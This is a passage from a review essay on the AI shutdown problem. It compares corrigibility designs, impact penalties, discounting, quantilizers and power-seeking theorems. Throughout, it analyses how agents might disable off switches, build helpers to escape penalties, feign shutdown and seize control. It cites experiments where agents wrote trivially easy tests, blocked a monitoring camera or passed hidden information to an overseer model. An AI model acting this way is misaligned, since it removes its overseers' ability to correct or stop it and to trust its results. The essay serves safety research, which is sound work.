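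This agent ranks its actions as though it will always refuse updates, so it has no reason to prepare for a shutdown or to build stoppable helpers. Hudson's remedy is to list the actions that create incorrigible agents and penalize them heavily. The primary agent also gets a free way to refuse updates to its helpers, but the same reward structure leads it not to use this option. The proof takes the list as given, but in practice designers would have to define what counts as creating an agent. A large penalty also gives the agent a strong incentive to find actions that designers left off the list.

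Hudson also proves that the transformation gives the agent no incentive to tamper with its goal, even if the agent learns a slightly wrong version of that goal. But the reward formula doesn't seem to give the agent a reason to keep the transformed goal either. A future in which the agent has gone back to the original goal gets the same score as one in which it hasn't, because both scores are calculated as if the agent will follow the original goal. Unless the list includes such a reversion, the agent might revert just to use slightly less computing power.

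Hudson tested the method on neural networks in two small grids. In the first, an agent heading to a target could disable tiles that sent shutdown signals, some from a proper source and some not. Agents trained with the transformation usually disabled only the improper tiles, while agents trained in other ways almost never limited themselves to those. In the second grid, agents earned rewards for picking fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit triggered an update. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation in this grid, but agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to seek an update.

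The method relies on people to notice when the agent needs correcting. By the time they do, the agent may have done permanent damage, or society may depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that such an AI would avoid some of the dangerous subgoals that other AIs share, and that developers might be able to train one with reinforcement learning. They also argue that it could act as a tripwire by shutting itself down once it became capable enough.

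Goldstein and Robinson's proposal deliberately drops the third requirement, that the agent must not try to cause its own shutdown. They argue that their design can overcome Soares and colleagues' worry that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea for an AI that also does useful work. The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbance, and it works on a secondary goal while it can't shut down. It runs in a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment) inside a much stronger one. The shutdown button is between the two, so an AI that breaks out of the inner sandbox can switch itself off at once.

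The design requires that any dangerous ability also enable the AI to open the inner sandbox. Developers could tell the AI about a website that shuts it down whenever anyone visits. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or could talk a person into visiting the site, would use this ability to switch itself off. To guard against manipulation, developers could also set puzzles about human psychology that open the inner sandbox when solved, and make them easier than manipulating a real person.

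Unlike most shutdown schemes, this one doesn't rely on people to notice that an AI has become too powerful, or to give up the benefits of running it. However, Conitzer lists many ways in which it could fail:

- The AI might launch other AIs first, to make sure that it has really shut down.
- Training to complete every instruction might lead it to finish the secondary goal before shutting down.
- Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox, until the AI had abilities they once considered too dangerous.
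- People might come to depend on an AI that couldn't shut itself down, and lose it when it finally found a way.

Conitzer expects the scheme to work best as a backup to other safety methods, but says that even then nobody can prove in general that it would do no harm. The scheme also limits what a task-limited AI could do, because an AI capable of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would presumably switch itself off before performing one.

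### Where each design leaves the difficulty

| Design | What supports it | What designers must still provide | Treatment of successor agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtman | Proofs that it switches goals correctly, plus simulations | A safe shutdown goal, a button that is costly to disturb, and surroundings that can't corrupt the agent | The agent protects its own goals, while helpers depend on penalties and expected incentives |
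| Nayebi | An exact proof for one decision, and a multi-step proof for very impatient agents | Measures of truth, impact and switch access that are accurate in every situation | The proof assumes that helpers inherit the agent's values |
| Hudson | Proofs that it accepts updates without performing worse beforehand, plus grid tests | Accurate predictions of long-run value, and a free way to refuse updates | The agent avoids a list of forbidden actions |
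| Goldstein and Robinson; Conitzer | Arguments | A goal of shutting down harmlessly and, in Conitzer's version, a sandbox that every dangerous ability opens | Unresolved |
| *Absolutist AI* | Arguments | Duties without loopholes, and training that instils them | Depends on the duties |

All three designs with proofs depend on someone being able to define a successor agent. Holtman's hobby club example shows why this is hard in practice: an agent's influence passes through people, companies and programs that it only partly controls. The designs improve on utility indifference because each rules out manipulation that earlier formulas rewarded, but nobody has yet solved the successor problem without assuming much of the answer.

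### What a failed search can show

If talented people worked for weeks without finding a good idea, that would be strong evidence that no easy solution exists, but only weak evidence that no solution exists at all. MIRI's evidence is somewhat stronger, because successive repairs gave the agent new reasons to influence whether the button is pressed or to ignore the button. But most of these repairs were variations on a single approach, in which the agent maximises a combined utility function.

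Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected to that approach. One argued that expected utility theory describes people, animals, companies and language models badly, partly because it ignores the resources that computation takes, so problems that arise within the theory may not affect real machines. A defender replied that it is still the best theory of rational agents available, and that people still use Newton's predictions even though his theory of gravity has gaps. Another reader answered that physicists know when Newton's theory breaks down, but nobody has a comparable rule for utility maximisation. On that view, MIRI's failure is strong evidence about ideal maximisers but much weaker evidence about the systems companies are likely to build.

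MIRI's claim that real-world complications never make the problem easier also seems too strong. In a simple model, an indifferent agent may value leaving its button alone exactly as much as interfering with it. In practice, interfering uses up a small amount of resources, so the agent would prefer to leave the button alone. Holtman, Hudson and Thornley all rely on this.

Holtman's and Hudson's constructions show that it is possible to specify a consistent agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it. MIRI also wanted a way of making decisions that was simple enough to guide training, and that an agent would preserve as it rewrote itself and pass on to everything it built. By that standard, a list of forbidden actions or a hard-wired set of values is a patch, which a cleverer agent may find a way around. Holtman comes closest to a design that preserves itself, because he proves that his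 agent has a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Hudson comes closest to solving the wider preference-learning problem, because the transformation covers any change of goal.

Researchers who propose constructions set a more modest standard, counting as a solution a proof that a specified agent has certain properties under stated conditions. Holtman acknowledges that no design can be corrigible in every possible universe. Thorstad narrows the goal differently, asking only for suitable behaviour in particular circumstances. These different standards help explain why Holtman could announce in 2020 that he had closed the main open points, while Clark still described the problem as unsolved in 2026. Nayebi and Hudson each present their work as filling a gap in the literature, and neither cites Holtman.

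All three constructions specify what an agent should maximise, but a network trained on a reward may learn to pursue something else. Proofs about the reward would then not apply to the agent's behaviour. When developers can't guarantee through an agent's design that it will stop, *The Law of Stop* recommends permissions and outside controls that limit what the system can do before anyone needs to stop it.

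## What limits on time, scope and side effects change

Designers can also limit the agent itself by shortening the period it cares about, giving it a job that ends, keeping it unaware of its shutdown button or penalizing it for side effects. Thornley's theorems offer a way to compare these limits. A limit protects the button if it makes one of the theorems' assumptions false in a helpful way, or if it leaves the agent willing to sacrifice less to interfere with the button than interfering would require. Each limit also reduces the useful work the agent can do.

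### Discounting the future

With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times as much as the same reward now. Suppose an agent will receive 100 units of reward in 20 steps, but only if it disables its off switch now. If γ is 0.9, that reward counts for 100 × 0.9^20 units now, so the agent would give up to about 12 units to secure it. If γ is 0.5, the agent would give up only about 0.0001 units. But an agent that discounts this steeply also passes up large gains that are much closer. It would not give up 1 unit now to gain 100 units seven steps later, because 100 × 0.5^7 is only 0.78.

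For Thornley, the key question about impatient agents is whether people can keep the sacrifice that interfering actually requires larger than any the agent would accept.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates that maximum for a simple agent. It earns 1 unit per step, and at each step people shut it down with probability p. It can instead spend one step seizing control, which always succeeds, and then work for ever. It does so if the other costs of seizing control are below

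C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is what the agent expects to earn after seizing control, and the second is what it expects to earn if it leaves people in charge.

| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Most the agent would pay, if seizing control takes a step | Most it would pay, if seizing control takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 | 49.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 | 4.74 |
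| 0.9 | 1% | Nothing | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Nothing | 0.67 |

Saklakov concludes that a very short-sighted agent essentially never fights for control. This result depends on the agent losing a step of work when it disables its switch. The last column shows that if it could disable the switch without pausing its work, it would give up something to do so in every case. The middle rows show that the agent has more reason to stop operators who press the button more often.

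Discounting affects how many goals favour staying on, as well as how much an agent would give up to do so. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in its training. If the discount factor γ is high enough, any reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for another state that the agent can keep returning to. Both functions fit the training equally well, because training never covered these states. A higher γ makes more of these swaps work, so a larger share of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

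This count is informative about real agents only if training is equally likely to produce each goal consistent with it. Thorstad finds that implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake merely because the situation is new, and he thinks current AI systems generalise in much the same way.

A low discount factor γ doesn't necessarily make shutdown attractive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example from Alexander Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. In this example, most reward functions make shutdown the least likely choice, whatever the discount rate. Discounting is therefore more reliable for reducing how much an agent would give up to avoid shutdown than for making it prefer shutdown.

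The discount factor, γ, may also change what resistance looks like. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when γ is 0, the most power-seeking move in one class of environments is towards the state with the most immediate exits. When γ is 1, staying put is always among the most power-seeking moves. A test that looks for one of these patterns could miss the other.

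### A hard cut-off

Designers can make an agent ignore rewards beyond a fixed horizon, instead of gradually discounting later rewards. An agent with a horizon of ten steps would give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 100 units seven steps later, but would give up nothing to gain 100 units 20 steps later. Thornley's patience theorem doesn't apply to anything beyond the horizon. His trade-off between usefulness and indifference doesn't apply there either, because an extra fact discovered after the horizon can't break a tie.

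In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents with a one-step horizon. To make these agents useful over longer periods, an overseer rates how much each action is likely to help later on and adds this rating to the immediate reward. The overseer has to give the rating before seeing what the action leads to.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them. If blocking the shutdown button lowers the agent's reward now but raises it over the next ten steps, this training rewards the agent for blocking it only if the overseer approves.

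None of their three experiments involved a shutdown button, but one involved similar interference. In a small grid monitored by a camera, an agent earned points for moving a block into a hole. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera and then score twice, while the single-step agent scored once and did not block the camera. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It learned to write trivially easy tests with ordinary training, while with the new method it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

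The method has several limits:

- It does nothing about harm the agent can do in a single step, so a step has to be smaller than the smallest dangerous act.
- The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is a good idea.
- If the overseer rates actions by what they actually lead to, the incentive to plan ahead returns. When a frozen copy of a model supplied the ratings by completing the task, the agent learned to pass it hidden information about loan applicants' nationality.
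- It removes one source of long-range scheming, but an agent could acquire long-range aims in some other way.

The method prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that an agent trained this way could have found AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, which they consider too weak to justify the loss.

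If an agent's horizon is several steps long, the cut-off moves forward with each step, so the agent always has some reason to avoid a shutdown in the next few steps. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent with a fixed cut-off. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text for a human operator, who types replies and awards points. It cares only about points in the present episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time anything it has said can affect the outside world, it has already received the episode's last point, so power in the outside world can't earn it any more points that it cares about.

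Cohen and colleagues prove that this agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human expert who sometimes takes over from it. They suggest it could propose new cancer research, for example. But nobody could run the agent, because it would have to consider every computable model of the world. The safety result also holds only in the limit. Inside the room, the agent still gains from influencing its operator. If a shutdown would cut short the current episode, the agent has a reason to talk the operator out of pressing the button.

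### A task that can be finished

Limiting the task seems less drastic than limiting foresight. Suppose a robot has to fill one cauldron, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Filling a second cauldron would add nothing. This looks like a task in Yudkowsky's sense, because extra effort can't make a full cauldron any better.

A robot can still make a full cauldron more certain through extra effort. When the only utilities are 1 and 0, the robot's expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch the robot off before it finishes, and it would otherwise succeed. Its expected utility is 0.95 if it leaves the button alone, and 1 if it disables the button first, minus any chance that disabling the button makes it fail.

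The incentive also persists after the cauldron is full. The robot's sensors might be faulty, or the cauldron might have a slow leak. If the robot is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, it can still gain up to 0.001 by checking again, posting guards or making sure that nobody switches it off. Even this tiny gain is reason enough to act, because the robot has no other use for its time.

A deadline helps because a robot that only needs the cauldron to be full at noon has no reason to protect itself after noon. Until then, it has the same reason to protect itself as it would without a deadline, although the gain from doing so can never exceed the chance that it would otherwise fail. A robot with an unbounded goal, such as filling as many cauldrons as possible, might gain far more.

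Designers could also make shutting down the last step of a robot's job. This depends on the robot learning to value finishing the job rather than making progress towards it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose only proper goal is to shut down, but which also gets some reward for steps that bring shutdown closer. The agent may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting that reward.

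### Settling for less than the best

The cauldron problem comes from maximising, so an obvious remedy is to have the robot stop when the result is good enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "satisficer" to mean an agent that takes the first action it finds whose value exceeds some threshold. Thornley's conclusions about behaviour all assume that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another, and a satisficer can violate that assumption.

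Suppose the robot accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success. Leaving the button alone has a 95% chance, so it passes, but disabling the button passes too. The robot's choice depends on the order in which it considers the two plans. If the designers set the threshold at 97%, leaving the button alone no longer passes, and the robot has to disable it. The designers therefore need to know in advance the best chance of success a plan can have without disabling the button, and that figure may change, much as it did for the fixed shutdown reward.

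A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since that is a good way to reach almost any threshold. Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer partly to avoid this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

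Taylor's main result limits how much worse a quantilizer can be than the ordinary distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely to take any particular action as it would be under that distribution, so its expected harm is at most ten times as high. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. Suppose a person doing the robot's job would disable the button once in a million jobs. A top-10% quantilizer would do so at most once in 100,000, and a top-1% quantilizer at most once in 10,000. The same limit applies to building a maximiser and to every form of interference, including forms the designers never thought of.

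The risk of interference grows with the number of decisions. At one chance in 100,000 per decision, a system that makes 10,000 separate decisions has up to about a 10% chance of interfering at least once. The limit also weakens when the job is hard. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer has to pick from the top millionth to have a good chance of finding that plan. Disabling the button is also a one-in-a-million plan, so the quantilizer could pick that instead. A quantilizer that is safe because it stays close to ordinary human behaviour is therefore unlikely to perform one of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low expected utility.

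Google DeepMind expects both designs to sacrifice too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict the agent's useful planning as well as its harmful planning. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is more favourable to restraint. It proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If designers restrict the agent's capabilities enough, however, the same imperfect goal can produce better results than people already have. The best level of capability lies between too little to be useful and enough to cause a catastrophe, and designers would have to find it without overshooting.

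### Agents that don't know about the button

A machine can't plan to protect a switch that it doesn't represent. MuZero is the clearest example, because it doesn't assign chances of shutdown to its actions. Thornley's First Theorem concerns agents that assign different chances of shutdown to different actions, so it doesn't apply to MuZero, whatever MuZero's preferences.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong explain that if people keep pressing a red button to interrupt a learning agent in the middle of something rewarding, the agent may learn to disable the button. They call an agent safely interruptible if it doesn't learn to prevent or seek interruptions.

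Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa doesn't because of one term in their learning rules. After each step, both methods adjust their estimate of how good an action was towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best available next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Suppose a robot can take a corridor or a detour. The corridor leads to a place where its best action is worth 10, but half the time an operator interrupts it there and makes it stand still, which is worth 0. The detour leads to an action worth 6, with no interruptions. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the corridor at 10 because it counts only the best action available there, while Sarsa values it at about 5 because it averages in the interruptions. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to take the detour, and in a richer environment it might learn to block the operator instead.

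Arbital explains that the repair is to update the Sarsa robot's estimate after an interruption as if the robot had gone on to take the best action. Orseau and Armstrong also show that an idealised learner, which no real computer could run, can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

These agents violate Thornley's Backward Induction condition because they don't correctly predict what will happen to them after an interruption. Thornley found it hard to see how an agent could be useful without satisfying that condition, but Q-learning shows that an agent can plan well in general and be wrong about this one kind of event. In the example, the Q-learning robot loses only a little reward through this mistake, since it earns 5 on average in the corridor and could have earned 6 on the detour.

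Arbital's objection is that the method relies on a "blindness" that an advanced AI is unlikely to have. A system with a general understanding of the world could work out what the button does without anybody pressing it. Language models have read about shutdown, and Schlatter and colleagues also explicitly warned them about it in their experiments. Keeping them ignorant would mean removing much of the knowledge that makes them useful as assistants, including what they know about computers and the people they work for.

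### Whether good behaviour carries over

A limited agent that accepts shutdown in testing will then work in conditions that differ from the test. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that small differences need not prevent shutdown. Suppose every nearly optimal agent in one environment shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, agents that are slightly closer to optimal will then shut down within N + 1 steps on average. The goal doesn't have to match human values, as long as the designers know what it is and it leads to shutdown, as a goal that steeply discounts the future can.

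The result requires that the agent never "play dead", meaning enter a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Even a tiny change to the environment can create such a state, and then the guarantee fails completely. For a task-limited AI, a practical example would be a process that appears to have stopped but can restart itself.

Gunter and colleagues also consider language models, whose behaviour changes only gradually as the text they receive changes. They derive a limit on how quickly the chance of failing to shut down can grow as inputs move away from the test inputs. This limit is most useful when engineers can keep working conditions close to test conditions, which is easier for a system with a narrow job than for a general assistant. Their definition of safety allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it eventually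 shuts down.

### Charging for side effects

The remaining kind of limit is on the agent's side effects. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2017 that an AI should maximise u − μR, where u is the utility of the task, R measures how far the world departs from what it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight given to R. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains, most later methods have the same structure. They define a baseline, often a world in which the agent does nothing, and penalise departures from it.

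The methods differ in what counts as a departure. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that it could have reached from the baseline. Smashing a vase makes every situation with an intact vase unreachable, while moving the vase to another shelf makes none unreachable, because the agent can move it back. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation gives the agent a set of side goals and penalises any change, up or down, in how well it could pursue them. The agent's score for an action a is

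task value − λ × (1/n) × Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

where Q_i is how well the agent could achieve side goal i after the action, n is the number of side goals and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In an invented example, the cauldron robot has three side goals. If it does nothing, it could achieve values of 4, 6 and 5 on them. Its operators will probably switch it off about halfway through the period that these goals cover, so disabling the button would double all three figures. With λ at 0.5, the robot's options score as follows:

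| Plan | Chance of filling the cauldron | Side-goal values | Average change | Score | Score if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the water round the rug | 95% | 4, 6, 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Carry it across the rug and soak it | 97% | 4, 4.5, 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Disable the button first | 100% | 8, 12, 10 | 5 | −1.50 | 1.00 |
| Press the button | 0% | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | −2.50 | −2.50 |

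The robot takes the careful route and leaves the button alone. It would also avoid subtler manipulation of its operators, without anyone having to define manipulation, because anything that makes a shutdown less likely raises what it could achieve on its side goals. In Thornley's terms, the robot violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because two otherwise identical trajectories get different scores if it tried to interfere in only one of them.

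The last column shows why a measure has to count gains as well as losses. Disabling the button takes nothing away from the robot, so a measure that counts only losses makes disabling it the best plan. Relative reachability has this weakness, because an agent that nobody can switch off can reach more situations.

With these numbers, the robot disables its button if the penalty weight λ is below about 0.007 and does nothing if λ is above 9.5. That range gives a designer plenty of room, but it is narrower for jobs that are meant to change a lot. A cure for a disease, for example, would greatly alter what many agents, including the one that found it, could do afterward. The penalty also can't distinguish deceiving the operators from reassuring them through good work, because both make a shutdown less likely.

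### Undoing good work, and leaving it to helpers

Several faults come from the choice of baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so once it has collected the reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, an AI that cured patients might have a reason to make sure they died when they would have without treatment.

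Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this, but it would give the agent a reason to prevent changes that happen even when it does nothing, such as people eating their lunch.

The usual fix is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as a new harm. But this baseline doesn't penalize harm the agent has already set in motion. If the agent left a tap running ten minutes ago, the room will flood even if it does nothing now. Designers can have the agent predict the delayed effects of each action before taking it, but this works only as well as the predictions.

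*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a different baseline, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021. It is what an agent would be expected to achieve if it handed every decision to a human. A human would have left the vase on the table, so this baseline would give no credit for breaking it. The agent would need a good model of what people do, though not necessarily of what they value.

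Successor agents are a harder problem. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong has pointed out that an agent can keep its penalty near zero by building a helper that pursues the main task and holds the agent's own abilities at their usual level, for example by obstructing the agent. The helper may become very powerful, and pressing the agent's shutdown button would then achieve little.

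One reply is to count the abilities of every helper, but that requires defining a helper, which Holtman's hobby club made difficult. Gunter and colleagues let designers count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has left no remote helpers running, but they concede this may be hard to measure in practice.

### Whether measuring impact requires human values

Every action has countless effects. A robot that fills a cauldron also moves the air, leaves footprints and uses water that somebody else might have drunk. If a measure of side effects counts all physical differences equally, the ones nobody cares about will outweigh the rest. Swapping one white pill for another is a much smaller physical change than spilling a bucket of water, but it might kill someone. A measure that ignores the air but counts the pill seems to need information about what people value, and the limit was meant to work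 without that information.

Attainable utility preservation partly answers this. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the idea, an action that greatly affects many different side goals will probably affect the goal people really have, so designers needn't know what that goal is. This is plausible for seizing power, which would help with almost any goal. It is less convincing for the pill, because the robot can pursue its side goals just as well after the patient dies, unless people react by switching it off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the underlying point that this method protects the agent's own options. It proposes instead to limit harm to the people in the agent's care, and to let the agent pursue its own objective only within that limit. That protects the patient, but designers have to say what counts as harm.

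Designers could instead let people teach the agent which side effects matter. The same paper describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose agent learns a penalty from feedback and then minimizes side effects without losing more than a set amount of task performance. An agent that does one job in one building may need only a few corrections. But it learns about the side effects that people notice and object to, which may not include the ones that matter most.

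Protecting the shutdown button may require less information about values than protecting everything else. A large gain in the agent's power shows up in almost any set of side goals, but harm to a patient shows up only in the right ones. So an impact measure that can't guarantee against harm in general could still discourage the agent from disabling its button. Nayebi combines such a measure with a rule against irreversible actions that a person hasn't explicitly approved.

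So far, these measures have had little bearing on the systems companies deploy. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) notes that they apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grids, partly because the measures require observing the state of the world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* tries to remove two of the obstacles. It replaces the estimates of how well the agent could pursue each side goal with any scoring function the designers choose, and it adjusts λ while the agent is running, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. Such a guarantee is valuable for minor harms like spilled water, but less reassuring for an agent that needs to disable its shutdown button only once.

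*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly tested agents built on language models for side effects rather than penalising side effects in training. In one test it describes, leading models wrote the same data again in 56% to 74% of cases when their first attempt was still in progress or the same request had arrived twice. Labels that allow a system to recognise a repeated request cut the rate from 28% to 4% in one comparison. This fix needs neither a general measure of impact nor a theory of human values, though someone had to identify the problem first. In the paper's own experiments, none of the trained models learned to ask for clarification on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. This result bears on the hope that a task-limited AI will ask about unclear orders.

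### Which limits remove the incentive

| Limit | Assumption it affects | Incentive to interfere with the button | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Weakens patience | Shrinks | The agent rejects slow investments |
| Hard cut-off | Ends patience beyond the horizon | Disappears for later gains, remains for earlier ones | Long plans depend on an overseer's foresight |
| Finishable task | None, since the agent still prefers better odds | Shrinks to the remaining chance of failure | Little, if the job is naturally bounded |
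| Satisficing | The agent may choose an option it likes less | Interference becomes optional, or necessary if the threshold is too high | The agent stops short of the best plan |
| Quantilizing | The agent may choose an option it likes less | Remains, but the agent rarely acts on it | The agent misses rare, excellent plans |
| No knowledge of shutdown | No action seems to change the odds of a shutdown | Absent while the ignorance lasts | The agent can't do jobs that need broad knowledge |
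| Safely interruptible learning | Backward Induction fails for interruptions | Interruptions don't create one | The agent plans badly around interruptions |
| Penalty for gains and losses of ability | Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Shrinks, and reverses if the penalty is large enough | The agent avoids large changes, including good ones |

Some limits remove the agent's incentive to interfere with the shutdown button by keeping part of the future out of its calculations. These limits suit a system that is narrow or works in short episodes, but they become harder to maintain as the system learns more about its situation or takes on longer projects. The other limits leave the incentive in place, so whether the button stays safe depends on whether the agent would lose more by interfering than it would gain.

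For a small job, that comparison can favour the operators. The cauldron robot gains at most 0.05 by disabling its button. If the operators protect the button well enough, disabling it would use up a tenth of the time the robot needs and so lower its chance of filling the cauldron by noon by more than five percentage points. The robot would then leave the button alone. The operators can reduce the gain further by setting jobs that they seldom need to interrupt. But they have to ensure that every way of interfering, including ones they haven't thought of, would lower the robot's chance of finishing the job by more than it gains, and a more capable agent will find ways that lower it less.

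## Whether a task-limited design is as hard as loading human values

Limits on time, scope and side effects protect an off switch best when the job is small. For bigger jobs, designers still need an AI that accepts correction, which may bring them back to a problem as hard as the one they hoped to avoid. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A task-limited AI worth building plans ahead and can affect its own shutdown.
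2. Training will produce agents that fit the theorems about shutdown.
3. Such agents need corrigibility.
4. Corrigibility is no easier to specify or instil than human values.

All four have to be true of the same machine.

### Useful machines and their switches

Whether a useful AI must plan ahead depends on what it is for. Yudkowsky had pivotal acts in mind, and a machine that could perform one would have to solve problems that have defeated people. According to MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, solving such problems means finding strategies that the programmers didn't foresee and getting round obstacles. A machine that can do this in its task can probably also find a way round its shutdown button.

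Many bounded jobs need much less. A program that reads X-rays makes no plans that a shutdown could interrupt. A system that only writes plans for people to carry out has fewer ways to protect itself, although it can still try to persuade its readers. Access to the switch is more common than long-range planning, since even a simple coding agent may be able to edit the files that control when it stops. The first premise is therefore plausible for the ambitious machines that motivated the task-limited strategy, but false for many systems that companies would want to buy.

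### What training leaves open

Developers don't choose an agent's preferences directly. They reward behaviour, and the agent may acquire any preferences that lead to the rewarded behaviour.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that this process could favour dangerous goals. An agent with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce those goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly.

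*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing the goal can redirect its choices. Options that keep an agent running usually leave more outcomes within reach, so more goals lead the agent to choose them. The result covers many imperfect decision-makers as well as ideal maximisers.

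In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar apply this to goals learned in training. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

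Now suppose that an agent meets a situation unlike any in its training. It can shut down, which brings a reward once, or enter a room where it can stay and collect a reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 in total. The swap described earlier, here between the reward for shutdown and the reward for the room, gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The following figures are invented:

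| Reward function | Reward for shutdown | Reward per step in the room | Total value of the room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5 | Shut down |
| A with the rewards swapped | 1 | 10 | 50 | Carry on |
| B | 3 | 10 | 50 | Carry on |
| B with the rewards swapped | 10 | 3 | 15 | Carry on |

Every function that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours carrying on, but the reverse isn't true, because a repeated reward can outweigh a larger single one. If there are n such rooms, each function that favours shutdown has n counterparts, one for each room, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This lower bound is 80% with four rooms and 90% with nine.

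Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. The agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from those compatible with the training rewards, rewards are never negative, there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent discounts the future only a little. The new situation must also be so different that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

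The second premise depends largely on the assumption that the agent learns a goal. An agent that maximises a reward function has complete and transitive preferences, which are among the main conditions of Thornley's theorems. Krakovna and Kramar's result is therefore about what such an agent would probably prefer, and gives no independent reason to think that training produces one.

### How likely each goal is

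Thorstad argues against the assumption that training is equally likely to produce every goal that fits the training data. On that assumption, walking away from the albino snake in his example would be no more likely than stealing it, and further options, such as killing it or using it to frighten children, would make walking away even less likely. If models generalise as he thinks they do, a model that has learned to honour stop requests should usually honour unfamiliar ones too.

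The CoinRun result partly supports him. The agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was closely related to the right one rather than random. This isn't wholly reassuring, because training had given the agent no reason to prefer the intended goal.

Thorstad accepts that models sometimes do badly in new conditions and that training may include too few shutdown requests, but he questions the older argument that staying on is useful for almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, and what serves one goal may not serve the set as a whole. To predict whether it will resist shutdown, we need to know its goals and how much weight each has.

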